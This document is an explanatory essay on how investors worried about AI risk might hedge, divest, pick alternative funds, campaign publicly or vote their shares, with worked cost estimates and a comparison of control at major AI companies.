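Some people who fear AI doubt that the donations would achieve much. One LessWrong user thought that technical research on AI safety had done almost no good and had perhaps made things slightly worse, because AI developers can use what it publishes. The same user did not object to funding public warnings or lobbying governments to shut AI research down. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is an awkward example. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has given more than $580 million to work on catastrophic AI risks, including $30 million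 in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, credits its grants with preparing people who could advise governments once ChatGPT arrived. An objector may think that the LessWrong user and Berger are both right, so the value of investing to give depends heavily on who receives the money.

### Mission hedging

Tallinn's remark that his giving is needed more when AI moves quickly is the basis of another argument, which Roth Tran (2017) named mission hedging in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* A charitable foundation can protect its cause, much as a company uses a hedge to protect its profits, by owning assets that gain value when the problem gets worse. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares so that it has more money in the years when more people smoke.

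Suppose a donor has $1 million to invest now and give away in five years. AI will progress either slowly or quickly, with equal odds. If it progresses quickly, safety work becomes more urgent, and each donated dollar does three times as much good.

| | AI moves slowly | AI moves fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fund without AI companies | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
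| Value of AI shares | $0.8 million | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Good done by each dollar | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Good done with the fund (millions) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Good done with AI shares (millions) | 0.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

The AI shares earn less on average and still do more good, because they pay when money is most useful. Roth Tran's formula separates the two effects. For each dollar that moves from the fund to AI shares, the change in expected good is

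E[U] × E[r_AI − r_fund] + Cov(U, r_AI − r_fund)

E is the average across possible futures, U is the good an extra dollar does, and r is the return on each investment. Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same time. In the example, a dollar does 2 units of good on average and the AI shares return 0.1 less per dollar than the fund, so the first term is −0.2. The covariance is 0.6, so the total is 0.4, which is the difference between 3.4 and 3.0.

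The covariance helps only if a donated dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran describes two ways this can happen. Each further bit of damage may be worse than the last, as when a species loses the final part of its habitat. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem, as when an advertising campaign persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit and so helps more people when there are more smokers.

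AI safety work may not be like this. If AI moved fast enough, researchers might have no time to use the money, and a dollar would do less good than if AI moved slowly. In the example, AI shares beat the fund only if a dollar does at least 1.4 times as much good when AI moves fast as when it moves slowly. A donor who thinks money will be most useful if progress slows should prefer assets that do well when AI disappoints.

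Other donors make this more likely. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the annual total would be about $37 billion, more than five times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. Only some of it would go to AI safety, but it would arrive in the same future in which the hedge pays, so the best projects might already be funded. If AI stocks crashed instead, donors with no connection to AI could be the scarce ones.

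Roth Tran also thinks foundations are generally too small for their share purchases to make the problem worse. As a rough check, buying $1 million of AI shares adds about $10,000 to AI spending, with a range of $1,000 to $100,000. The hedge adds as much good as $400,000 of donations would do in the slow future. It would backfire only if each added dollar of AI spending did more harm than the good done by $40 of those donations, or by $4 of them if the purchase added $100,000.

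She suggests that a foundation worried about its reputation could use stock options to gain without owning the shares. She also limits her advice to organisations with a particular cause. A university has no special reason to hedge against climate change, and she told the American Economic Association that she was not arguing against divestment in general.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum extended mission hedging to individuals and to AI, but only in large markets, where other investors would supply the money anyway. Someone who gives a harmful start-up its first funding may enable activity that would not have happened otherwise. By this argument, an objector could hedge with an index fund or a call option but not by investing in a developer's first funding round.

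### Testing the idea on AI shares

Readers of that essay tried to estimate the benefit for AI, and changes in their assumptions reversed the answer. One reader assumed that a dollar would be ten times as useful if advanced AI came soon, and found that AI shares were worth an extra 2 percent a year to a donor. Another thought this ignored how much large price swings reduce growth over time. For example, a fund that falls by half and then rises by half has lost a quarter of its value. Correcting for this turned the benefit into a loss of 1.1 percent a year. Assuming that a dollar would be a hundred times as useful turned it into a gain of 24 percent.

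In 2022 another contributor to the forum built a more detailed model to compare two places a donor to AI safety could put the next dollar: a basket of AI shares, or the best ordinary portfolio, which uses borrowed money to increase the return. The model has two versions of the ordinary portfolio, one of them for investors who believe they can beat the market by choosing cheap shares and shares that have recently risen.

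| Investment | Expected yearly return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds from the whole world | 5% | 9% |
| Shares chosen to beat the market | 9% | 13% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% |

The answer depended mostly on two other inputs. The first was how much the speed of AI progress varies from year to year, which the contributor estimated at about 4 to 20 percent using the yearly revenue of American industries, scores on AI tests and forecasts of when AGI would arrive. The second was the correlation between AI shares and that progress. Across American industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns averaged only about 0.2. Chipmakers' shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely above the S&P 500's 0.15. The contributor thought that even a carefully chosen basket of shares would probably not exceed 0.5.

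With the world portfolio as the alternative, AI shares were the better choice only if the correlation was high enough:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Less than 10% | No plausible figure was high enough |

AI shares did worse than the portfolio meant to beat the market, even on optimistic assumptions. They also did worse in a version of the model where money grows until AGI arrives and then pays for safety work. The contributor was 70 percent confident that donors should not add AI shares as a hedge.

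The main reason to hold a diversified portfolio instead of AI shares is that its price swings are small, so an investor can borrow to enlarge it and earn more than AI shares do at the same level of risk. Most index savers cannot borrow cheaply or would not want to, and the contributor thought that these investors probably should hedge a little. A donor who expects AI companies to beat the market by even 1 percentage point a year might also prefer their shares to the world portfolio, but that is a bet on returns, unrelated to the donor's cause.

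The inputs also predate the AI boom. In 2022 AI was a small part of Google's business and Anthropic had no listed shares. AI shares may follow AI progress more closely now, which would favour the hedge. But the contributor left out any harm from buying the shares. A saver whose S&P 500 fund has 30 percent in AI companies also has much of the hedge already, so under the model that saver has little reason to buy more.

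### Wanting the companies to win

All these plans assume that the investor will still judge AI companies fairly when the time comes to donate, speak or vote. Wei Dai doubted this. An investor may come to rate a developer's safety plans too generously, keep quiet about its failures or find reasons to oppose a law that would halve the share price.

Some experimental evidence suggests that small holdings change political views. Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters moved towards parties that favoured the peace process. Jha and Shayo thought that trading had made the voters more aware of what conflict costs the economy, so the change may have come from learning rather than bias. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with AI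 shares. Comparing owners with non-owners would prove little, because many owners bought the shares after deciding that the companies were trustworthy.

The evidence that ties to AI companies bias AI safety funding is mostly suspicion. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic. He has argued for safety measures that do not slow companies down. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some critics see motivated reasoning in this, and quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder, of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. But a grantmaker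 could also turn the group down because it honestly thinks a pause would fail, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reason applies.

A modest bias could cancel the benefit of hedging. In the example, AI shares raised the good done from 3.0 to 3.4, but that gain would disappear if owning them led the donor to choose grants that were 12 percent less useful on average. A donor who stopped supporting campaigns for regulation could lose more than that.

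Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures, moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial source. If so, they can no longer grow richer from that stake, but they could still hope it rises because they would have more to give away. One participant in a forum discussion thought that nearly any donor would like to have a billion dollars to give.

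Omidyar Network, the investment group of eBay's founder and his wife, took a different view of owning part of a developer. One of its leaders contacted Anthropic to ask whether the company wanted an investor who cared about its mission as well as the returns, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Owning a stake may give a careful investor some influence but make it less independent.

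METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety and several similar groups have published no policy on gifts from developers' staff. The Next Web argues that as more of the money for checking AI companies comes from AI shares, independent scrutiny becomes "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A law that hurt those companies would then also cut the budgets of the groups that had called for it.

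An individual objector can compare holdings by how much each would lose under such a law. Suppose the law halved the price of AI shares and left other shares unchanged, taking the S&P 500 from about 7,400 to about 6,300. The figures for the call use the same pricing model as before, with a volatility of 14 percent.

| Holding | Value before | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private stake in a developer | $100,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
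| S&P 500 fund | $100,000 | $85,000 | 15% |
| One call contract, strike 10,000, expiring December 2029 | $17,600 | $4,000 | 77% |

The call would lose the largest share of its value, but private investors probably still have the strongest conflict of interest, because they may know the founders, hope to invest in the next funding round and be unable to sell if they change their minds. The call's owner has no such ties, and a small contract may be a minor part of their wealth. But the law would take away most of their chance of a $1 million payout, so the conflict could be nearly as strong for someone who bought the call as their only protection against losing a job. The index saver would lose the least, and some of the fund's other companies might gain from the law.

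Holding puts or selling AI shares short would not make an objector neutral either, because they would profit from bad news about the companies and might be too quick to believe it. An objector who wants the call option anyway could, before buying it, write down which laws they would support and show the list to a friend who owns no AI shares.

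## What can an objector hold instead, and at what cost?

An objector who wants weaker ties to AI companies can begin by selling a little. In *Analyzing divestment*, Christiano (2019), then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that many people should cut their investments in harmful companies because the first dollar they take out costs them almost nothing. He explained his reasoning in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019).

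### Why the first dollar is the cheapest

Someone with a well-diversified portfolio is like a walker at the top of a rounded hill. One step in any direction barely lowers the walker, but the ground falls away faster with each further step. If an investor moves a fraction x of a portfolio worth W out of AI shares and into other shares, the yearly cost is approximately

cost = (a / 2) × σ² × x² × W

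Here a measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and σ is the volatility of the difference between the returns on AI shares and on the shares that replace them. The cost is the sum that would compensate the investor for a slightly worse balance of risk and return.

Suppose AI shares have a volatility of 25 percent, other shares have 15 percent, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then σ² is 0.025. Setting a to 2 suits someone who is content to hold nothing but shares when they return about 6 percentage points a year more than safe bonds. The table applies these figures to $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund, about $30,000 of it in AI companies. The last column uses the central pass-through of 1 cent per dollar, so the true figures in that column could be ten times smaller or larger.

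| Moved out of AI shares | Cost each year | Cut in AI spending (once) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.25 | $10 |
| $5,000 | $6.25 | $50 |
| $10,000 | $25 | $100 |
| $20,000 | $100 | $200 |
| $30,000 | $225 | $300 |

Selling all the AI shares cuts spending by 30 times as much as selling $1,000 of them, and costs 900 times as much.

Christiano also answered the common worry that other investors will buy whatever the objector sells. They do so most readily when the shares move almost exactly like the rest of the market, but in that case the objector loses hardly any diversification by selling. The effect of selling and its cost to the objector shrink together, so their ratio stays about the same.

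Higher fees can easily cancel the benefit of a fund that excludes harmful companies. Christiano and his interviewer compared such a fund, charging 0.1 percent, with an index fund charging 0.074 percent. On $100,000 the difference is $26 a year, about what an investor would lose from reduced diversification by moving $10,000. Christiano therefore preferred a small separate fund that would bet against the worst companies and buy similar ones. An investor could put 0.1 or 1 percent of their wealth into it and leave the rest alone. He expected the total effect to be modest, and smaller than campaigners tend to assume.

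The calculation also assumes that the investor thinks the market has priced AI shares correctly. Someone who expects them to beat other shares by 2 percentage points a year gives up, by their own estimate, $20 a year on even the first $1,000 moved out of them. Many people who fear AI expect its shares to do better than others because they think the technology will be powerful.

### Sell, or keep the shares and donate?

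Halstead (2019) argued in *Is impact investing impactful?* that investors can do little good in large, efficient markets such as stock exchanges. He thought they had a better chance with start-ups, with companies that serve poor customers, or where they know something other investors don't.

In a reply to Christiano, Hauke Hillebrandt, who wrote a report on impact investing with Halstead, accepted that the first dollar of divestment is free. He thought this mattered little, because the cost rises with every further dollar and a special fund would be expensive to set up for so few customers. Christiano had suggested that an investor might give up less than $1 to reduce a harmful company's output by more than $5. Hillebrandt doubted this, since companies could then cheaply shrink their competitors by betting against their shares. Even if each dollar given up cut output by $10, he calculated,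 ending a fossil fuel industry with $10 trillion of yearly sales would cost $1 trillion, which he thought would do more good if spent on clean energy research.

The same ratio gives a similar result for AI. Cutting $725 billion of spending by 1 percent would cost about $725 million. By the estimate used earlier for offsetting, that is at least seven times what the AI safety community spends in a year.

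This is a strong argument against a large campaign to starve AI companies of capital, but it doesn't show that one saver should keep every AI share. Over ten years, moving the first $1,000 costs $2.50 and prevents about $10 of AI spending. On the earlier assumptions, offsetting that $10 would take a donation of about $5.50 to an effective health charity, so selling is cheaper. The next $1,000 costs $7.50 to move, and from then on donating is cheaper. If each dollar moved prevents 10 cents of AI spending instead of about 1 cent, selling stays cheaper for roughly the first $11,000. People who reject offsetting in principle will not accept this comparison, and for them the cost of selling matters only if it is more than they can bear.

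### Funds with less AI in them

A fund that excludes the technology sector can still hold large AI companies. ProShares sells a fund that holds the S&P 500 without the companies that the index classes as information technology. It excludes Nvidia and Microsoft but keeps Amazon, which is classed with retailers, and Alphabet and Meta, which are classed with media and communication companies. At the end of July 2026, Alphabet made up 8.6 percent of the fund, Amazon 5.6 percent and Meta 3.2 percent, according to Trackinsight's *ProShares S&P 500 Ex-Technology ETF*. These three companies, which are among the largest buyers of AI data centres, together made up more than 17 percent of the fund.

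Excluding a sector also increases the weight of the remaining companies. Two weeks earlier, Amazon made up 4.4 percent of a fund that holds the S&P 500 without health care, according to Pensions & Investments, and it would have made up slightly less of the full index. An objector who moves to the fund without technology therefore ends up owning more of Amazon.

The fund is fairly cheap. Stock Analysis' *ProShares S&P 500 Ex-Technology ETF (SPXT)* listed its yearly fee as 0.09 percent in November 2026, though Pensions & Investments' *SPXT* had listed 0.13 percent in July. Plain S&P 500 funds can charge as little as 0.03 percent.

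Another fund leaves out the S&P 100, an index of about a hundred of the largest American companies. This removes Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but Pensions & Investments reported that technology still made up 23 percent of the fund in July. Its largest holdings included KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, and Sandisk, which makes memory chips. The fund is therefore a better fit for someone who objects only to the companies that train models than for someone who also objects to their suppliers.

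An equal-weighted fund puts the same amount of money into every company in an index, about 0.2 percent each for the S&P 500. If 30 of the 500 companies count as AI companies, they make up only about 6 percent of the fund. The fund also resets its holdings to equal amounts every few months, so during an AI boom it keeps selling AI shares and buying others.

In 2026, a LessWrong contributor who expected AI companies to grow quickly, but wanted them to develop AI more slowly, surveyed the main kinds of investment. The contributor preferred small American companies to large ones, and most foreign funds to American ones. Small-company funds still own power, mining and hardware businesses that serve data centres, but they invest very little in AI developers.

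| Fund | AI companies still in it |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Nearly 30% |
| S&P 500 without technology | More than 17%, in Alphabet, Amazon and Meta |
| S&P 500 without the S&P 100 | Part of the 23% in technology, mostly suppliers |
| S&P 500, equal weights | About 6%, if 30 companies count |
| Small American companies | Few developers, some suppliers |
| Developed Europe | Nearly 4% in ASML, plus smaller suppliers |

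Investing only outside the United States does not reliably avoid the AI industry, because TSMC, which makes AI chips, accounts for more than a tenth of many emerging-market funds. A saver who moves entirely to Europe also gives up American hospitals and supermarkets, and so loses more diversification than in the earlier calculation.

Direct indexing is more exact, and MoneySense mentions it as a way to exclude a single company. A broker's software buys the shares in an index individually, and the customer can leave some out. An objector could drop every AI company, or only halve their weights to keep the cost low. Providers commonly charge 0.1 to 0.4 percent a year. MoneySense's columnist would keep an index fund that added Anthropic, even with strong reservations about owning the company.

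Tax can cost more than any of these fees. Suppose half of the $30,000 in AI shares is profit and the investor pays 15 percent tax on it. Selling then costs $2,250, as much as ten years of lost diversification would cost. The investor can avoid the tax by keeping the old shares and putting new savings elsewhere. Not buying $1,000 of AI shares should have about the same effect on the companies as selling $1,000 of them.

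### Bonds

Government bonds fund AI only to the extent that governments spend money on it. The LessWrong contributor thought AI was a small part of public spending, though a larger one in the United States than elsewhere. But moving the whole $30,000 into safe government bonds would cost the same investor about $560 a year, after allowing for the lower risk, compared with $225 for moving it into other shares.

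A corporate bond fund often lends to AI companies directly, so it may be worse than the share fund the saver wanted to leave. Five large technology companies accounted for about a fifth of the bonds that financially sound American companies sold in the first ten months of 2026. If a fund puts a tenth of its money into new bonds each year, in proportion to what companies sell, a saver with $10,000 in it lends those five companies about $200 a year, or $2,000 over ten years.

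Other lenders would have supplied most of the money anyway, so the bond fund adds less to AI spending than it lends. But $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund adds only about $30 of AI spending, and the same amount in the bond fund would add as much if each dollar lent raised that spending by just 1.5 cents. Nobody has measured how much each dollar lent adds. Broad American bond funds carry less of this risk because they hold mostly government and mortgage debt, with roughly a quarter in corporate bonds.

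### Metals, bitcoin and land

The LessWrong contributor also looked for investments that might slow AI down by making it more expensive. Chips and data centres need silver, gallium, germanium, indium and ruthenium, which mines mostly produce as by-products of other metals. A zinc mine won't dig more zinc just because the price of germanium rises, so hoarding these metals could raise their prices without increasing supply much. The investor would have to buy the metal itself, since buying shares in mining companies would help them produce more. Buying gold might backfire, because extra gold mining also produces silver.

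Buying silver plausibly raises AI companies' costs, but other buyers would pay most of the increase. Suppose that buying $10,000 of silver makes all other buyers together pay an extra $10,000 that year, and that AI companies and their suppliers use 2 percent of the world's silver. They would pay $200 more, while makers of solar panels, electronics and jewellery would pay $9,800 more. The effect might be much smaller, since people who already own silver would sell some as the price rose. When the objector eventually sells, the price falls and AI companies pay less.

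Bitcoin mining competes with AI for electricity, sites and hardware. The network pays "miners" new coins for doing enormous numbers of calculations, so a higher price makes mining more profitable. Miners currently receive about 450 new coins a day, or about 0.8 percent of the existing 20 million each year. If buying $10,000 of bitcoin raised the value of all coins by $10,000, miners would earn about $80 more a year. They would spend only part of that on things AI companies also want, which would raise the prices of those things very slightly. Mining companies have also turned many of their sites into AI data centres, so power connections that a high bitcoin price helps fund today may serve AI later. The contributor was unsure about the long-run effect because selling more hardware to miners could also help chipmakers expand.

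The contributor thought that buying homes would have no effect on AI, but that buying farmland suitable for a data centre and refusing to sell it might raise building costs. Few savers can buy such land. A property fund is no substitute, because some of the largest listed landlords, such as Equinix and Digital Realty, own data centres.

### What abstaining has cost since 2023

With dividends, the S&P 500 returned about 26 percent in 2023, 25 percent in 2024 and 18 percent in 2025. The equal-weighted version returned about 14, 13 and 11 percent. By the end of 2025, $10,000 invested in each at the start of 2023 would have grown to about $18,600 in the ordinary fund and $14,300 in the equal-weighted one. Not all of the $4,300 gap comes from AI, since the equal-weighted fund also holds less of other very large companies.

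The fund without technology lagged less. ETF Database reports that it returned 16.4 percent a year over a recent three-year period, compared with 18.9 percent for the average fund in its category, which covers large, fast-growing companies and usually includes a lot of AI. Over five years it was slightly ahead, with 9.4 percent a year against 9.1 percent. The comparison depends heavily on the starting date, because technology shares fell sharply in 2022.

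None of these figures measures what abstaining will cost from now on. AI companies' shares did well after 2023 because their profits, and the profits investors expected from them, grew much faster than investors had predicted. Today's share prices already include those expectations, and paying more for the same future profits means a lower return. If current prices are fair, leaving out AI companies costs the investor with $100,000 about $225 a year, compared with about $12,000 in 2023 alone, when the returns of the two S&P 500 funds differed by about 12 percentage points. If AI companies do worse than investors expect, the objector earns more by leaving them out.

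*Divesting sectors*, from Then Do Better, discusses the investor Jeremy Grantham's evidence that leaving out one sector has made little difference to returns over long periods, perhaps because 400 to 450 companies always remain. That is reassuring for someone excluding oil or tobacco, but AI companies make up a much larger part of the index and belong to several sectors, so the past may be a poor guide to excluding them.

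Abstaining would also cost more if it worked, because whoever bought the cheaper shares would earn more than the objector, as in the model by Davies and Van Wesep. If abstaining is nearly free, too few people are probably doing it to affect the companies.

### When the pension plan offers one fund

Many savers cannot use any of these funds in the account that matters most to them, their workplace pension. The employer picks a short list of funds, and sometimes every share fund on it holds AI companies at their market weights.

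The people who run such plans are unlikely to remove AI companies on moral grounds, because American law requires them to act solely in the interest of the plan's members and to provide those members with benefits. Universities have more freedom with their endowments, but *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (2026) urges trustees to commit to not divesting and to invest only for risk and return. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, who wrote it, accept that divestment may be legal under narrow conditions, but object to it mainly on practical grounds.

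Leaving an employer's retirement plan altogether usually costs an objector far more than the AI spending it prevents. Suppose an employee pays in $3,000 a year and the employer adds $1,500. Through an S&P 500 fund, about $1,350 of that goes into AI companies, which leads to about $13.50 of extra AI spending. An employee who refuses to join prevents that spending but loses the employer's $1,500.

A saver with money elsewhere can make up for the plan's lack of choice. Someone with $50,000 in the workplace fund and $50,000 in their own account can halve their total AI holding by excluding AI companies from their own account, which costs about $56 a year by the earlier formula. American savers can also usually move their money to an account with more choice when they leave the job.

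### What would count as neutral?

An index fund, often called the neutral choice, is neutral about prices because the saver doesn't bet that any company is worth more or less than its market price. It isn't neutral about AI. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion argued that even someone who owned no AI shares would gain if AI made the whole economy more productive. To be neutral about AI, that person might have to bet against AI companies.

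The effect of selling AI shares also depends on how AI would change the objector's wages. A translator might have $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund, including $30,000 in AI shares, and future earnings worth $600,000 today. If AI's success doubled the value of those shares and cut the value of her future earnings by 5 percent, she would gain $30,000 on the shares and lose $30,000 in pay, so she would have no financial stake in whether the companies succeed. If she sold the AI shares, she would lose $30,000 if the companies succeeded, which would give her a reason to hope they fail.

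An engineer who builds data centres is in the opposite position. If the same success raised the value of his future earnings by 5 percent, he would gain $60,000 in total. Selling the AI shares would remove only half of that gain. He would have to bet another $30,000 against the companies or change jobs to remove the rest.

An objector who worries about bias should therefore look at their pay and savings together, and may find that an ordinary index fund is closest to neutral. That will not satisfy someone who objects to taking part, because the translator whose gains and losses cancel still owns shares in Nvidia.

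## Does public divestment or shareholder voting do more than selling quietly?

An objector who sells AI shares quietly affects the companies only through the share price. On the earlier central estimate, each dollar sold cuts AI spending by about 1 cent. Selling publicly might also change what people think of the companies and, in time, the laws that govern them. An objector who keeps the shares can vote on how the companies behave.

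### What earlier campaigns changed

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *Does divestment work?* (2015) that a public divestment campaign is misguided if it aims to cut a company's profits directly by lowering its share price. Evidence from South Africa supports him. In the 1980s, campaigners pressed universities and pension funds to sell shares in companies that did business there under apartheid. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan later found that the campaign had a negligible effect on the companies' market value, according to *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022).

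Yet many companies did leave South Africa. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) credits student protests with forcing out IBM, Ford and General Motors, among others. A company may leave because its customers, staff and legislators make staying unpleasant, even if its shares never fall. But governments were also acting against apartheid, so nobody can say how much the protests achieved alone.

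Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that most universities sold only a few shares they held directly, both over South Africa and in the 2000s over the war in Darfur, in western Sudan. The University of California went furthest, voting in 1986 to sell $3.1 billion of holdings. When a company leaves a country, a state-owned company may replace it. After a long campaign, Talisman, a Canadian oil company, sold its stake in Sudan in 2003 to an Indian state oil company.

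The campaign against fossil fuels is much larger. By 2022, 1,508 institutions with $40 trillion in total assets had pledged to divest, though the shares they promised to sell were only part of that sum. Many universities promise to sell only their "direct" holdings, which are few. Harvard directly held about $1.6 billion of its $53.2 billion endowment in 2024.

Kemp and colleagues accept that the divestment campaign has done fossil fuel companies little financial harm. They think such campaigns work by making an industry disreputable, which makes it easier for governments to regulate. They cite a study by Bergman that found small direct effects but significant changes in public debate. They also credit investor campaigns with some part in tobacco taxes and in the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. These accounts are plausible, but they don't measure the investors' influence,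 since doctors and diplomats were pressing for the same laws. Ellen Quigley, one of the chapter's contributors, helped bring about Cambridge University's decision to divest from fossil fuels.

Public opinion can be hard to move. Rode and colleagues pooled 76 experiments that tried to change people's views on climate change and found very small effects, with policy preferences harder to shift than beliefs. Stigma may even repel people, as Corner (2015) warned early in the fossil fuel campaign in *Why demonising support for fossil fuels could backfire on campaigners*.

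### Would stigma work on AI companies?

Chamberlain (2013) reported a study of past campaigns which found that a bad reputation can drive away suppliers, recruits and customers. AI companies may be especially vulnerable because they compete for a small number of researchers. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested, without any shareholder having to sell.

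Kemp and colleagues list four conditions under which investor campaigns tend to succeed, and rate several global dangers against them.

| Condition | Climate change | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organised campaign by investors | Yes | Yes | No |
| An obvious villain | High | High | Mixed |
| A better investment to switch to | High | Low | Mixed |
| Investors' leverage | High | Medium | Medium |

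Kemp and colleagues rate AI "mixed" on villains because the companies that do dangerous research also do much of the research on safety. The ratings are their own judgements. They knew of no campaign that had proposed moving investments to prevent dangerous AI, and no sizeable one seems to have begun since. An objector who announces a sale today therefore has no sizeable movement to add to, unlike a student at a fossil fuel protest.

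Even so, a very small chance of changing the law could matter more than the sale. Selling $30,000 of AI shares cuts AI spending by about $300. A law that reduced the $725 billion of yearly AI spending by 1 percent would cut it by $7.25 billion, so raising the chance of such a law by 1 in 24 million would, on average, cut spending as much as the sale. Writing to a legislator may well raise the chance by that much, and it doesn't require selling. Selling first might make the letter more convincing, since a legislator may wonder why someone who fears AI developers owns shares in Nvidia, which supplies them.

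### Keeping the shares in order to vote

Selling also raises a moral puzzle, which the philosopher Boonin describes. Every sale needs a buyer, so if owning part of an immoral company is wrong, the seller helps the buyer do wrong, which also seems wrong. Someone who objects to ownership only because it causes harm can reply that selling lowers the price slightly, whoever buys. The puzzle is harder for someone who thinks owning shares is itself participating in the company's wrongdoing, because selling only passes that participation to another person.

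An owner who keeps the shares can try to change the company instead. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, built a model to compare the two approaches. Each company in it can pay a fixed cost d to prevent harm h to other people. Some shareholders care about others a little, which the model represents with a weight λ between 0 and 1. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company votes to prevent the harm if

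λ × (h − d) > s × d

Suppose a company can spend $1 billion to prevent $3 billion of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000, while society would gain $2 billion. That shareholder votes for the change if they value a dollar for other people at more than one twenty-thousandth of a cent (λ above 0.0000005). If most shareholders care that much, the vote passes. The result also holds when they vote on all their companies at once, because the losses and the benefits grow together.

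Selling is worthwhile only for people who give much more weight to others' welfare (a higher λ) than voting requires, because each seller bears a cost while other investors offset much of the effect. In the model, nobody sells unless the most concerned investors are willing to pay most of the cost of preventing the harm themselves. Selling works better than voting only when most shareholders care about nobody else, because then every vote to prevent the harm fails.

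The model fits AI badly because in it everyone knows how large the harm is, while in reality most investors do not share the objector's view of the risk. Even a generous shareholder will vote against a costly safeguard if they think the danger is imaginary, whereas a selfish one who expects a 1 percent chance of dying each year should vote for it. An objector therefore has to persuade other shareholders that the risk is real, which does not require owning many shares.

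Votes in the model are also free and binding. Real resolutions cost money to propose and rarely bind American boards, though director elections are binding. Engine No. 1, a small investment firm, won seats on Exxon's board for three directors who favoured climate action. It owned $40 million of Exxon shares and spent $30 million on the contest, according to Edmans and colleagues. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that savers could share such costs through funds that promise to press companies for change.

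### Rewarding the better companies

Edmans and colleagues compare avoiding a harmful industry altogether with buying shares in those of its companies that reform. Blanket exclusion makes it harder for every company in the industry to expand, but it gives managers no reason to reform, because investors avoid their companies whatever they do. Buying shares after a company reforms raises the share price, which rewards the manager but also helps the company grow.

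As an invented example, suppose a company does 100 units of harm a year. If a large investor refuses to own it, the company shrinks by 2 percent and does 98 units. If the investor instead promises to buy shares once the company reforms, and it does, the company grows by 2 percent. The promise then reduces harm more than refusing to own the company if the reform cuts harm per unit of business by more than about 4 percent. A 10 percent cut would leave 91.8 units, while a 3 percent cut would leave about 99.

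Edmans and colleagues think exclusion may suit makers of controversial weapons, whose products are hard to make less harmful, while conditional buying may suit oil companies, which can develop clean energy. Either approach could suit AI, depending on what the objector believes. Someone who thinks outside testing and strict limits on training would remove much of the danger has a reason to buy shares in companies that accept them. But if any system smarter than people will probably escape control, as other objectors believe, the only change worth rewarding is an end to developing such systems.

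The strategy also works only if managers believe the investor's promise to buy shares after the reform. An investor who cares only about harm has no reason to keep that promise, because buying would then just help the company expand. An investor who also wants profit will buy, so their promise is more credible. Other traders weaken both this strategy and exclusion, but they weaken exclusion more because they buy the shares it makes cheap.

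Few savers can make such a promise. The model's investor is large enough to move the share price and announces the conditions in advance. When someone quietly sells $5,000 of Meta and buys Microsoft, neither company's managers can learn anything from the trade.

### Who casts the votes?

Fund managers usually vote on behalf of people who own index funds, though the largest managers now let some investors choose among a few voting policies. Managers judge proposals mainly by financial returns. Edmans and colleagues note that BlackRock began opposing many climate resolutions because it did not think they served its clients' long-term financial interests.

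At several of the main AI companies, even a united vote by outside shareholders would lose.

| Company | Who has control | What outside shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Protest, but not win |
| Alphabet | Its two founders, with slightly over half of the votes | Win only if a founder agrees |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Nobody has a majority | Win if the large fund managers join them |
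| Anthropic | A trust designed to choose most of the directors | Little over who runs the company |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors | Little over who runs the company |

Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares that carry ten votes each. If he opposed a proposal and 30 percent of the other votes supported it, the proposal would receive only about 12 percent of the total. Investors therefore often look at "independent support", which usually leaves out the votes of founders and other insiders.

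Unlike a founder who holds special shares, the members of Anthropic's trust are not supposed to profit from the company. Anthropic created the trust to protect its stated mission, so the trust could resist shareholders who want faster growth as well as an objector who wants the company to stop. Its value to an objector depends on whether the trustees would use their power against the company's commercial interests, and they have had little occasion to show publicly that they would.

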